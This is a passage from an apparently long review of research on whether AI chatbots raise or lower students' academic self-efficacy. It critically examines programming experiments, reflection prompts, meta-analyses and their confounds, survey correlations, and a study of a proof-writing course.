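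The students answered a questionnaire on their programming self-efficacy at the start, did five exercises during those two hours, and then answered the questionnaire again. After that, they had 40 minutes to write two harder programs without any outside help. This order suits a study of self-efficacy because students rated themselves after practising with AI but before finding out how they would do without it.

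| Part of the questionnaire (scale of 1 to 5) | ChatGPT: before, after | Other resources: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and persistence | 3.80, 3.99 | 3.72, 3.80 |
| Self-regulation | 3.56, 3.61 | 3.31, 3.34 |
| Complex programming tasks | 2.73, 3.39 | 2.56, 2.81 |

Li and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the groups in self-regulation and complex tasks after the practice, and concluded that ChatGPT raised programming self-efficacy. Their table doesn't support this conclusion for self-regulation. The ChatGPT group was 0.26 points ahead before the practice and 0.27 points ahead after it, and both groups' scores had barely changed. The gap became statistically significant only because the scores were less spread out after the practice.

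Confidence about complex programming tasks rose by 0.66 points in the ChatGPT group and 0.25 in the other group, a difference of about half a standard deviation. On the questions about independence and persistence, which come closest to the belief that one can manage alone, the ChatGPT group gained 0.11 points more, too little to distinguish from chance. Students reported only whether they believed they would persist, and the researchers did not observe whether they did.

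ChatGPT users scored higher on the exercises (21.1 out of 24, against 17.8), but on the test, which students took without help, the two groups scored about the same (17.8 and 17.6). The ChatGPT group's test programs had a better style, with clearer names and comments, but were less often logically correct and more often lacked required functions. Two hours with ChatGPT seem to have left students more confident about hard programming but no better at it. Bandura's theory predicts this kind of inflated belief when people credit themselves with a success they had help with.

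The rise in students' confidence may not be inflated, however. The questionnaire adapts a scale from 1998, before ChatGPT existed, and Li and colleagues do not report telling students whether to imagine having help. Students who imagined writing complex programs with ChatGPT had good reason to feel more capable than they had earlier that day. Maier and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by asking people to predict their score without AI, and they found no inflation, though people may find it easier to judge their ability in fractions than in unfamiliar programming.

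Screen recordings show that ChatGPT users copied code about 13 times each and wrote their own about 4 times, whereas the others copied 6 times and wrote 11 times. Within the ChatGPT group, students who copied wholesale scored about 16 on the unaided test, and those who questioned and adapted the answers scored about 19. Better programmers may be more likely to question the answers, so this doesn't show that copying lowered the scores. Li and colleagues don't report whether the copiers were the ones whose confidence had risen.

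The abstract also says that ChatGPT harmed "long-term knowledge transfer", but students took the test right after the questionnaire, and the overall scores did not differ. The paper contains no evidence about how students programmed weeks later.

### Prompts to stop and reflect

*I'm Not as Good as AI* (Jiang and Xu, 2026) tested whether asking students to question a chatbot's answers, which might help them learn more, also affects how they feel. Jiang and Xu gave ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, to all 148 participants, most of whom were studying business or management at a Chinese university. The students had 40 minutes to read a short text about social media and academic performance and write a response of 250 to 300 words.

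Half of the students received extra prompts at three points. Before using ChatGPT, they had to decide what they would use it for, what they would do themselves, and how they would judge its output. Halfway through, they had to check that the output agreed with the text. At the end, they had to say which parts of the response were based on their own understanding, what they had changed and why, and what still needed checking. The other half received neutral instructions of similar length.

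Afterwards, the students with prompts were less anxious (3.10 against 3.78 on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 0.63) and had higher academic self-efficacy (5.20 against 4.80, an effect size of 0.44). Students in odd-numbered seats received the prompts and those in even-numbered seats did not, so the more confident students are unlikely to have ended up in one group. The groups had also been almost equally confident about the task before it began. However, neighbours had different instructions, and 23 percent of the students without prompts said that they had received some. If they had read a neighbour's prompts, the true effect may be larger.

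Jiang and Xu then estimated how much of the 0.40-point difference in self-efficacy was due to lower anxiety. The prompts lowered anxiety by 0.68 points, and students with one point more anxiety had about 0.42 points less self-efficacy than others in the same group. Multiplying these figures gives roughly the indirect effect they report, 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 0.43. The other 0.14 points would have some other cause. Jiang and Xu call this remainder significant, but the margin of error they give for it is implausibly small for a study of this size, so the 0.14 points could well be due to chance.

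The calculation is valid only if anxiety affects self-efficacy and not the reverse, but the students rated both at the same time. The prompts may instead have made them feel more capable, which then relaxed them. A rough calculation in that direction attributes about 0.25 of the 0.68-point fall in anxiety to higher self-efficacy, so the data fit that account too. Both accounts are compatible with Bandura's theory, in which tension and self-doubt increase each other. Jiang and Xu accept that their figures are suggestive and don't establish which changed first.

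The last prompt offers a possible explanation that doesn't involve anxiety, because it made students look for their own contribution to the response just before they rated themselves. Under Bandura's rule about attribution, this should help, since a student who has just listed the parts she understood and the changes she made can credit herself for them. Schunk's remark to children that they had been working hard may have had much the same effect. Jiang and Xu point out that they cannot tell which prompts mattered, because every student in that group got all three.

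The self-efficacy questions were about "tasks like this" and didn't specify whether ChatGPT would be available. Since the students had just done such a task with ChatGPT, many probably had assisted work in mind. Nobody marked the responses, and there was no task without AI, so it is unclear whether the added confidence was warranted. The experiment is good evidence that reflection helps students who are already using a chatbot feel more capable. But no group worked without AI throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chatbot had raised or lowered their self-efficacy.

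### Pooling the trials

Trials with 55 or 148 students leave wide margins of error, so researchers have combined the results of many trials. Deng and colleagues reviewed 69 experiments with ChatGPT published between December 2022 and August 2024. According to *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*, a summary by the University of Maine at Presque Isle, students with ChatGPT performed better, were more motivated and reported less mental effort, but the review did not find that ChatGPT changed their self-efficacy.

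Two later meta-analyses reached different results on self-efficacy. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* (2026), a conference paper, pooled 56 studies with 5,215 students and also found no significant effect on self-efficacy. *The Impact of AI on Learners' Self-Efficacy* (Ren, Stephens and Lee, 2026) included only studies that measured self-efficacy and found a large average rise.

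| Meta-analysis | Studies included | Average effect on all outcomes | Effect on self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 69 studies of ChatGPT, 62 of them pooled | 0.70 | None found |
| *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?* | 56 studies of generative AI | 0.69 | Not significant |
| Ren and colleagues | 23 studies of any kind of AI, 2005 to 2025 | – | 0.76 (0.47 to 1.05) |

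The disagreement is likely due in part to differences between the tools. Nine of the 23 studies that Ren and colleagues pooled used educational robots, and these had the largest average effect, 1.19. The average for two studies of intelligent tutoring systems was 0.23, which is not statistically significant. Learning with a robot may raise a student's confidence in ways that asking a chatbot for an answer does not.

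A second reason is that the other two analyses had less data. "No significant effect" can mean that an effect is absent or that the estimate is too imprecise to detect one. The conference paper has 91 results spread over at least seven outcomes, an average of 13 or fewer each. With so few small studies, an analysis could miss a modest rise or fall in self-efficacy.

The results behind Ren's average also vary widely. Sixteen of the 23 studies found a significant rise, two found a significant fall and five found neither. The researchers calculate that about 90 percent of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. If future studies vary as much as these did, a new one could plausibly find anything from a drop of 0.6 standard deviations to a rise of 2.1. A teacher can therefore learn very little from the average of 0.76 about what will happen with a particular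 tool in her own class.

The average may also be too high. Ren and colleagues report an average of 0.56 when they weight the studies strictly by precision, so that large studies count most, and 0.76 when they give small studies more weight. They prefer the second figure because the studies differ so much. The small studies must have tended to find larger effects, perhaps because small trials with disappointing results often went unpublished, or because small trials used more intensive teaching. A statistical test for this pattern just missed significance (p = .073), and Ren and colleagues conclude that publication bias is not substantial, but a test on only 23 studies can easily fail to detect such bias.

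The average effect in the four engineering studies is 0.06, but the margin of error runs from −0.82 to 0.94, so the true effect could be large in either direction. Ren and colleagues suggest that direct answers may deprive engineering students of a source of self-efficacy, since their subject depends on personal understanding and practical experience. This is close to Bandura's argument about mastery experience, but four studies are too few to test it.

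### What the comparison groups were doing

In *ChatGPT in education*, Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025) used Deng's meta-analysis as an example. They checked whether the researchers in a subset of its experiments had described exactly what students did with ChatGPT, described what the comparison group did instead, and used a final test that measured learning. Only a small minority of these experiments met all three conditions. Weidlich and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet confidently credit the gains to ChatGPT, and that the pooled figures may be too high or too low.

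Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026), in *Color Me Confounded*, then checked all 69 studies, and others from a similar meta-analysis by Wang and Fan. They looked at whether the two groups in each study had received the same kind of teaching, equal practice with the test material and equal time. Many studies had given the ChatGPT group something extra, and many others described their groups too vaguely to tell. They give the example of a study in which one group solves problems with ChatGPT and the other with no help. If the first group learns more, the reason might be ChatGPT, or that any help is better than none.

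The same problem affects self-efficacy. Suppose a ChatGPT group gets feedback on every draft and the comparison group gets none. Bandura would expect feedback to change what students believe they can do, whether it came from a chatbot, a teacher or an answer key. A rise in self-efficacy would then be evidence about feedback, not about ChatGPT specifically. Jiang and Xu's experiment is less prone to this problem than most, since both groups had the same tool, task and time. The Massachusetts course is more prone to it because the AI section got permission, training and disclosure rules together, as Rojas and colleagues acknowledge.

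Lawson and colleagues also found studies in which the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test. This could help explain why Deng's review found better performance without higher self-efficacy. If students did better because they could use ChatGPT, they had no reason to think they had become more able, and their unchanged self-ratings would be accurate.

The pooled questionnaires also do not all measure the same belief. Some students will have rated what they could do with AI and others what they could do alone, often without the researchers knowing which. If AI raises confidence in assisted work and lowers confidence in unaided work, an average over both kinds of rating could be near zero even though both effects were real. A meta-analyst can't separate the two kinds of rating if the original questions didn't distinguish them.

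The evidence on performance has weakened as well. In April 2026, the journal retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis, which had reported an effect of 0.87 on learning performance, because discrepancies undermined confidence in its results. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, a reanalysis, had already reached the conclusion in its title. Deng's separate review still stands, but it isn't independent evidence, because it includes 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles.

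### Surveys of AI use and confidence

*A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 survey studies with 25,251 university students and found an average correlation of .495. AI literacy here means understanding AI and being able to use it well, not how much students use it. Because these were surveys rather than experiments, the correlation doesn't show that learning to use AI makes students more confident.

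Part of the correlation probably comes from the questionnaires. Students who think highly of themselves will tend to say they are good both with AI and at their studies. Wan and colleagues found that the correlation was weaker when researchers measured AI literacy objectively and stronger when they used self-rating scales they had written or assembled themselves. The same tendency may explain why higher self-rated AI literacy was associated with less accurate self-assessment in the LSAT experiments.

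Before the writing task, Jiang and Xu asked students how often they used generative AI for their studies. Those who used it more tended to have higher self-efficacy after the task, with a correlation of .20. But frequent users had also been a little more confident about the task beforehand (.22), and students who were more confident at the start tended to be more confident at the end (.45). Among students with the same initial confidence, the correlation between AI use and later self-efficacy falls to about .12, which could be due to chance in a group of 148.

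This doesn't prove that AI use has no effect. Months of using AI may have made students confident before the start. Bandura raised a similar objection to comparing people with equal past performance. More statistical adjustment can't resolve this, because the survey measured students on only one day.

It is just as hard to tell whether students' beliefs about AI come before or after they use it. Contractor and Reyes (2025), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at a selective American college where more than 80 percent had started using AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. Most believed that AI improved their learning, and the groups of students who believed this more strongly also used AI more. They may have started using AI because they expected it to help, or come to believe it helped by using it. The researchers' later experiment at Middlebury gives some reason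 to doubt that use creates the belief, since the students allowed to use AI gave lower estimates of its benefit than the others did.

A negative correlation between confidence and AI use also doesn't show which one affected the other. In one course on mathematical proofs, the less confident students used the chatbot more. Their doubts may have come first, as they seem to have done for the students who told Ren and Cho why they let AI write their emails.

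AI could raise confidence in a class where the heaviest users are the least confident. Suppose half of the students start the semester with an average self-efficacy of 50 out of 100 and the other half with 70. Only the less confident half use a chatbot, and it raises their self-efficacy by 5 points. A survey at the end of the semester would show users at 55 and non-users at 70, a 15-point gap that looks like harm. A survey in the first week, before anyone had used the chatbot, would have shown a 20-point gap.

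## The proof course in which less confident students used the chatbot more

Students who doubt themselves have more reason to ask for help, so low confidence may cause heavy AI use as well as result from it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) followed 153 students in a proof-writing course at Carnegie Mellon University. They measured self-efficacy once, before giving the students two AI tools. They then counted how often each student used the tools and compared scores on exams taken without AI. They did not observe persistence.

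### A chatbot and a feedback tool

The course covered logic, sets, relations and how to write proofs. To prove a statement, a student has to build a chain of reasoning in which every step follows from earlier ones, so she may understand a finished proof without being able to write one.

One tool was a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and answered any question about mathematics. The researchers instructed it to give hints and ask guiding questions, much like the tutor version in Turkey, but students could push it for more help. In one conversation, a student pasted in a divisibility problem and answered the chatbot's first question with "I don't know, tell me." The chatbot gave the next step. When the student then wrote "Tell me the answer", it gave another step.

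The other tool gave feedback only on proofs that students had already written. It highlighted the weak passages, explained what was wrong with each, and commented on the proof as a whole. Students could not chat with it, so they could not ask it for a solution.

### Better homework but no better exam

After the first of three midterm exams, the researchers randomly assigned 75 students to get both tools right away and 78 to get them after the second midterm. Only the early group could use the tools for the fifth and sixth homework assignments, and 59 of the 75 did so at least once.

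The early group scored 2.56 points higher on that homework, after adjusting for earlier homework scores. Both groups averaged above 95 out of 100, with bonus questions pushing some scores past 100, so there was little room for a larger gain.

On the second midterm, the early group averaged 70 and the late group 72. After adjusting for first midterm scores, the early group was 2.5 points behind, with a margin of error from 5.6 points behind to 0.7 ahead. The estimated loss is about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the same as the loss among students in Turkey who used GPT Base. The difference is not statistically significant, but an effect that small is easy to miss in a study of 153 people. The result makes a sizeable benefit unlikely.

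Students in the late group could also use ChatGPT or any other outside help at home, because the course restricted it only in exams. That would shrink any difference between the groups, as in the Massachusetts economics course.

*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper, also compared the groups on the third midterm, by which time everyone had the tools. The early group was 2.5 points ahead, again within the margin of error. The first version, *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025), includes a survey of study time. After the second midterm, both groups reported spending about 7.6 hours a week on the course, so there is no sign that the tools led students to work less. But only a little over half of the students answered the survey both times, and hours of study are at best a loose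 measure of persistence.

### Confidence and the number of messages

After the first midterm, the researchers measured self-efficacy by asking students to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "I'm certain I can understand the ideas taught in this course" and "I think I will receive a good grade in this class."

None of the four items mentions writing a proof. Two of them concern how well the student expects to do in the class, and a student may expect a good grade because she plans to work hard or get a lot of help. On one of Bandura's scales, students would instead have rated their confidence that they could write each of a series of increasingly difficult proofs. The answers therefore measure something broader than self-efficacy for proofs.

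Between the second and third midterms, when everyone had both tools, 106 of 152 students used the chatbot and 90 asked for feedback on a proof. Among students with the same score on the second midterm, those who were one point more confident sent 39 percent fewer messages to the chatbot and made 31 percent fewer requests for feedback. These percentages compound, so if the statistical model predicts 100 messages from a student who rates herself 4, it predicts 61 from one who rates herself 5 and 37 from one who rates herself 6.

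Exam scores predicted chatbot use less clearly. Among equally confident students, those who scored 10 points higher on the second midterm sent about 17 percent fewer messages, but this difference was not quite statistically significant. So students' confidence in their ability, and not only their performance, seems to have influenced how much they used the chatbot.

Among students with the same self-efficacy, second midterm score and number of feedback requests, those who sent the chatbot 100 more messages scored 3.02 points lower on the third midterm, on average. Students who requested more feedback scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

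The researchers also ran the analysis in a way that gives less weight to very high message counts. The link between messages and exam scores was still negative, but a student who sent 10 messages would score nearly 4 points lower than one who sent none, while a student who sent 200 would score only 1 point lower than one who sent 100. It is hard to believe that ten messages could lower anyone's exam score by 4 points, so if this version describes the data well, much of the gap probably comes from differences between the students who used the chatbot and those who didn't.

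### The indirect path

Chen and colleagues combined these results in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between students' confidence and their exam scores is explained by their use of the chatbot.

They first estimated how chatbot use varies with confidence. Among students with the same second midterm score, one more point of self-efficacy went with 20.62 fewer messages. Each message went with 0.0302 fewer exam points. Multiplying the two gives the indirect path:

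20.62 × 0.0302 = 0.62 exam points

A student one point more confident would therefore score 0.62 points higher as a result of sending fewer messages, with a margin of error from 0.12 to 1.56. The same method gives an estimate for each of the other routes.

| Route from self-efficacy to the third midterm | Exam points per point of self-efficacy |
|---|---|
| Through the second midterm score | 1.98 |
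| Through chatbot messages | 0.62 |
| Through feedback requests | −0.29 |
| Through the second midterm, then chatbot messages | 0.21 |
| Through the second midterm, then feedback requests | −0.05 |
| Not through any of these | 4.18 |
| Total | 6.64 |

Chatbot use accounts for about 9 percent of the link between confidence and exam scores. Most of the link is unrelated to how much students used the tools. Some of that unrelated part may be an effect of confidence, and some probably reflects ability that the second midterm didn't capture.

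### Why heavy users may have scored lower

Chen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that students let the chatbot supply reasoning they needed to practise. The chatbot's logs give some support for this. A computer classifier labelled 659 conversations by the student's opening request, and 51 of the 106 users started at least one conversation by asking for a complete answer.

The other explanation is that struggling students seek more help. Suppose two students are equally confident and both score 70 on the second midterm. One understands the next topic, sends 10 messages and scores 75 on the third midterm. The other finds the topic baffling, sends 150 messages and scores 71. The researchers' model would predict this 4-point gap from the 140 extra messages, but the second student's trouble with the topic caused it. The chatbot may even have helped her, since she might have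 scored 68 without it. Adjusting for the second midterm can't remove this bias, because her difficulty began after that exam.

The mediation analysis has the same problem. The 0.62 points would be a causal effect only if low confidence caused the extra messages and those messages caused the lower scores. But the researchers did not manipulate students' confidence, and students chose how many messages to send. Chen and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences between students may contribute to both links.

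The randomized comparison doesn't settle whether using the chatbot lowers exam scores. If each message lowered a student's score by 0.03 points and students averaged, say, 50 messages between exams, access to the chatbot would lower the average score by 1.5 points. That is well within the margin of error on the second midterm. The early group also had the feedback tool, which may have offset some of the harm, if there was any.

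Chen and colleagues nonetheless recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. Their data give some reason to prefer feedback on a student's own attempt. But students always received the two tools together, and the researchers acknowledge that their estimates don't establish that the tools had different effects. A single chatbot message and a request for comments on a whole proof also provide very different amounts of help.

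If the chatbot did any harm, some of it may have come from its mistakes. One student, trying to count the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks, chose two of the four jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each, which gives 84,480 hands. The right answer is 103,776, because the other three cards can include a pair or three of a kind. The chatbot told the student that the method counted some hands more than once, when it actually left some out. Current models are much less likely to make that mistake. But a learner who gets a wrong diagnosis of her own work can't learn from the failure, and she may conclude that she doesn't understand counting when she had missed only one kind of hand.

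### Surer of the answer, not of the next problem

The researchers interviewed 19 student volunteers about the tools. One said the system made them more confident "after I've done the problem", because they knew their solution was correct. The student answered "not entirely" when asked about new problems.

Only the answer about new problems concerns self-efficacy. The contrast also fits the randomized result, in which homework improved but exam performance did not. A student who checks every proof with an AI before handing it in has good reason to trust the proofs she submits, but she learns less from the checking about what she could do in an exam.

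Most of the other interviewees made the same distinction. According to the 2025 version, 11 of the 19 said the tools had not changed their confidence in their mathematical ability, and 7 described a slight rise. Nobody's account suggests a large loss of confidence, although the people who volunteered for an interview about a tool may be those who got on well with it. Several worried about relying on the tools, and one said that easy access to information made them forget things.

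### Confidence and AI use in programming courses

Researchers had also found less confident students using AI more in an earlier course, an introductory programming class at Towson University in the United States in spring 2023. Margulieux, Prather and colleagues (2024) describe the study in *Self-Regulation, Self-Efficacy, and Fear of Failure Interactions with How Novices Use LLMs*. The instructors encouraged students to use AI. The researchers measured students' self-efficacy for programming at the start and end of the semester, and asked about their AI use on six assignments. The main analysis covers about 40 students.

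| AI use over the semester | Self-efficacy at the start | Self-efficacy at the end | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (12 students) | 3.31 | 4.25 | 0.94 |
| Medium (8 students) | 3.03 | 3.77 | 0.74 |
| High (19 students) | 2.77 | 3.35 | 0.58 |

The heaviest users started out least confident, so using AI in that course can't have caused their low confidence. They also tended to have lower grades already and a greater fear of failure, either of which could have led them to use AI. ChatGPT had been out for about two months at most when the course began, so earlier AI use is unlikely to have shaped their confidence much.

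Margulieux and colleagues conclude that self-efficacy rose at about the same rate in all three groups, because the differences in the rise were not statistically significant. But the gap in average self-efficacy between low and high users grew from 0.54 to 0.90. With so few students, the data are compatible both with equal rises and with AI use holding confidence back. Grades could also explain the wider gap, since students who used AI less earned higher grades, and good results build confidence.

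The link between chatbot use and grades is hard to interpret. Marina Lepp and Joosep Kaimre surveyed 231 students in an object-oriented programming course at the University of Tartu in Estonia, which allowed AI for homework but banned it in tests. Petrova (2025) reports in *Frequent AI chatbot use associated with lower grades among computer science students* that students who said they used chatbots more often scored lower on both programming tests and the final exam. They also said they struggled less with homework and tried fewer solutions to each problem. Trying fewer solutions could be a sign of lower persistence, but a student who gets a working answer sooner has less need to try another.

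Lepp and Kaimre did not measure self-efficacy, as far as the published accounts show. The university's announcement, Research in Estonia's *Frequent use of artificial intelligence may hinder students' academic performance* (2025), offers two explanations: struggling students turn to AI, and relying on it hinders learning.

The pattern was weaker in a later run of the same course. Lepp (2026), in *Patterns of Learner–AI Interaction and Academic Performance in an Object-Oriented Programming Course*, surveyed 210 students and found that AI use correlated with scores at −.12 to −.19, so it accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in scores. When she grouped students by how they used AI, the groups did not differ significantly on any test.

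The groups did differ in how they rated their own understanding, on a four-step scale from a blurred grasp of most topics to being able to use the ideas to solve problems. The question is close to one about self-efficacy. Students who never used AI averaged 3.67 and the heaviest users 3.19. The heaviest users also found the homework and the first test harder, yet the groups had earned similar grades in the previous programming course. This is roughly what we would expect if self-doubt, more than lack of ability, drives students to AI. But Lepp asked about understanding and AI use in the same survey, in the eleventh week, so heavy use may have come before the lower ratings.

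A third Estonian study, *Understanding Generative AI Use in Programming MOOCs* (Lepp, 2026), surveyed 369 people taking two online programming courses. Those who had programmed before were about as likely to use AI as those who hadn't, though experience is not the same as confidence. In the shorter course, people who did not use AI completed about twice as many of the six optional exercises (2.1 against 1.0). In the longer course there was almost no difference. Doing optional exercises is a reasonable sign of willingness to keep trying, but people who like programming may both avoid AI and do more exercises.

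All the Estonian figures on AI use come from students' own reports. In a small American pilot, *Motivations for Using AI Tools in an Introductory Programming Class* (Varone, Fudge and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (.09) between such reports and the logs of a course chatbot. One student who reported never using AI had logged several sessions. The reports weren't necessarily wrong, since some students may have used other chatbots that the logs didn't cover. Among the 33 students who used the course chatbot, the number of logged prompts was unrelated to midterm grades. In a preliminary analysis, though, students who mostly asked for solutions had lower grades, and those who mostly asked for explanations had higher ones. As in the fraction experiments, students chose what to ask for.

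### A loop from low confidence to less mastery

These findings fit a loop that Bandura described for help in general and Ren and Cho proposed for emails. A student who doubts herself asks the AI for more answers, so she solves fewer problems alone and has fewer mastery experiences. Her self-efficacy falls, or doesn't rise as her classmates' does, and she asks for more answers the next time. *Supportive University Climate and AI Dependence Among Undergraduates*, a survey study, describes much the same idea and notes that data from one point in time can't test it.

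The evidence for each step is uneven.

| Step | Best evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Low self-efficacy leads to more AI use | Less confident students later used AI more in the proof course and at Towson | An experiment that changes students' confidence and then counts their requests |
| More AI use leads to less mastery | Randomized experiments in Turkey and with chess players, where the AI gave direct answers | Evidence that less confident students are the ones who lose most |
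| Less mastery lowers self-efficacy | Studies that follow students over time, such as Talsma's | Repeated measures of self-efficacy among students using AI |
| Lower self-efficacy leads to still more AI use | None in these courses | The same students measured through at least two rounds |

Miller's experiments support the first step, since people who believed they were bad at coping handed the task to someone else. But the task was dealing with a threat, and they handed it to a person, not a chatbot.

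Zhang (2026), in *The relationship between academic self-efficacy and GenAI dependence among college students*, tested the first step by surveying 428 Chinese students twice, three weeks apart. Those with lower academic self-efficacy reported more dependence on AI in the second survey, partly because they felt more stress and thought AI was more useful. Zhang didn't measure dependence in the first survey, so the students may have been just as dependent then.

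Alqahtani (2026), in *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, found the reverse among 227 students in Riyadh. Those who depended more on AI had higher self-efficacy. This seems odd because the dependency scale included questions about feeling less confident without AI. One explanation is that the self-efficacy questions were about coping with academic work in general, and a student who always has a chatbot open can truthfully say she copes well. Another is that some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, which would raise both scores.

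Researchers need to ask students separately about their ability to program with AI and without it. Prather, Margulieux and Kharitonova (2026), in *Measuring Student Self-Efficacy for Programming with Generative AI*, developed a five-question scale for students' belief in their ability to program with AI, and found that it measures something different from an existing scale of programming self-efficacy. With both scales, researchers could test the loop's prediction that students who rely on AI grow more confident with it and less confident without it.

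A rough calculation suggests that each pass through the loop would lower confidence only slightly. If every link in the proof course were causal, a student who was one point less confident on the seven-point scale would send about 21 more messages and lose 0.62 points on the next exam. The standard deviation of scores was roughly 15 points, so the loss is about 0.04 standard deviations. In Talsma's analysis, students who performed one standard deviation worse ended up about 0.2 standard deviations less confident. The student's confidence would therefore fall by another 0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.01 points, one-hundredth of the original gap.

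That figure is an average over everyone who used the chatbot, and it could be much larger for a student who asks for complete answers every week. It also includes only what she learns from her exam results, and she may lose confidence each time she has to ask for help, before she gets a grade.

Help could also start a loop in the opposite direction. One student Chen and colleagues interviewed felt "less hopeless" and more willing to start a problem, knowing that help was there if they got stuck. Students who start more problems get more practice, provided they do some of the solving. In the 2025 version of the study, students with lower self-efficacy used the feedback tool more before the final exam, and those who used it more scored higher. The indirect link from low confidence to lower scores through chatbot use was no longer significant. But students had again chosen how much to use the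 tools, and the October 2026 paper leaves out the final exam, stating that data collection ended at the third midterm.
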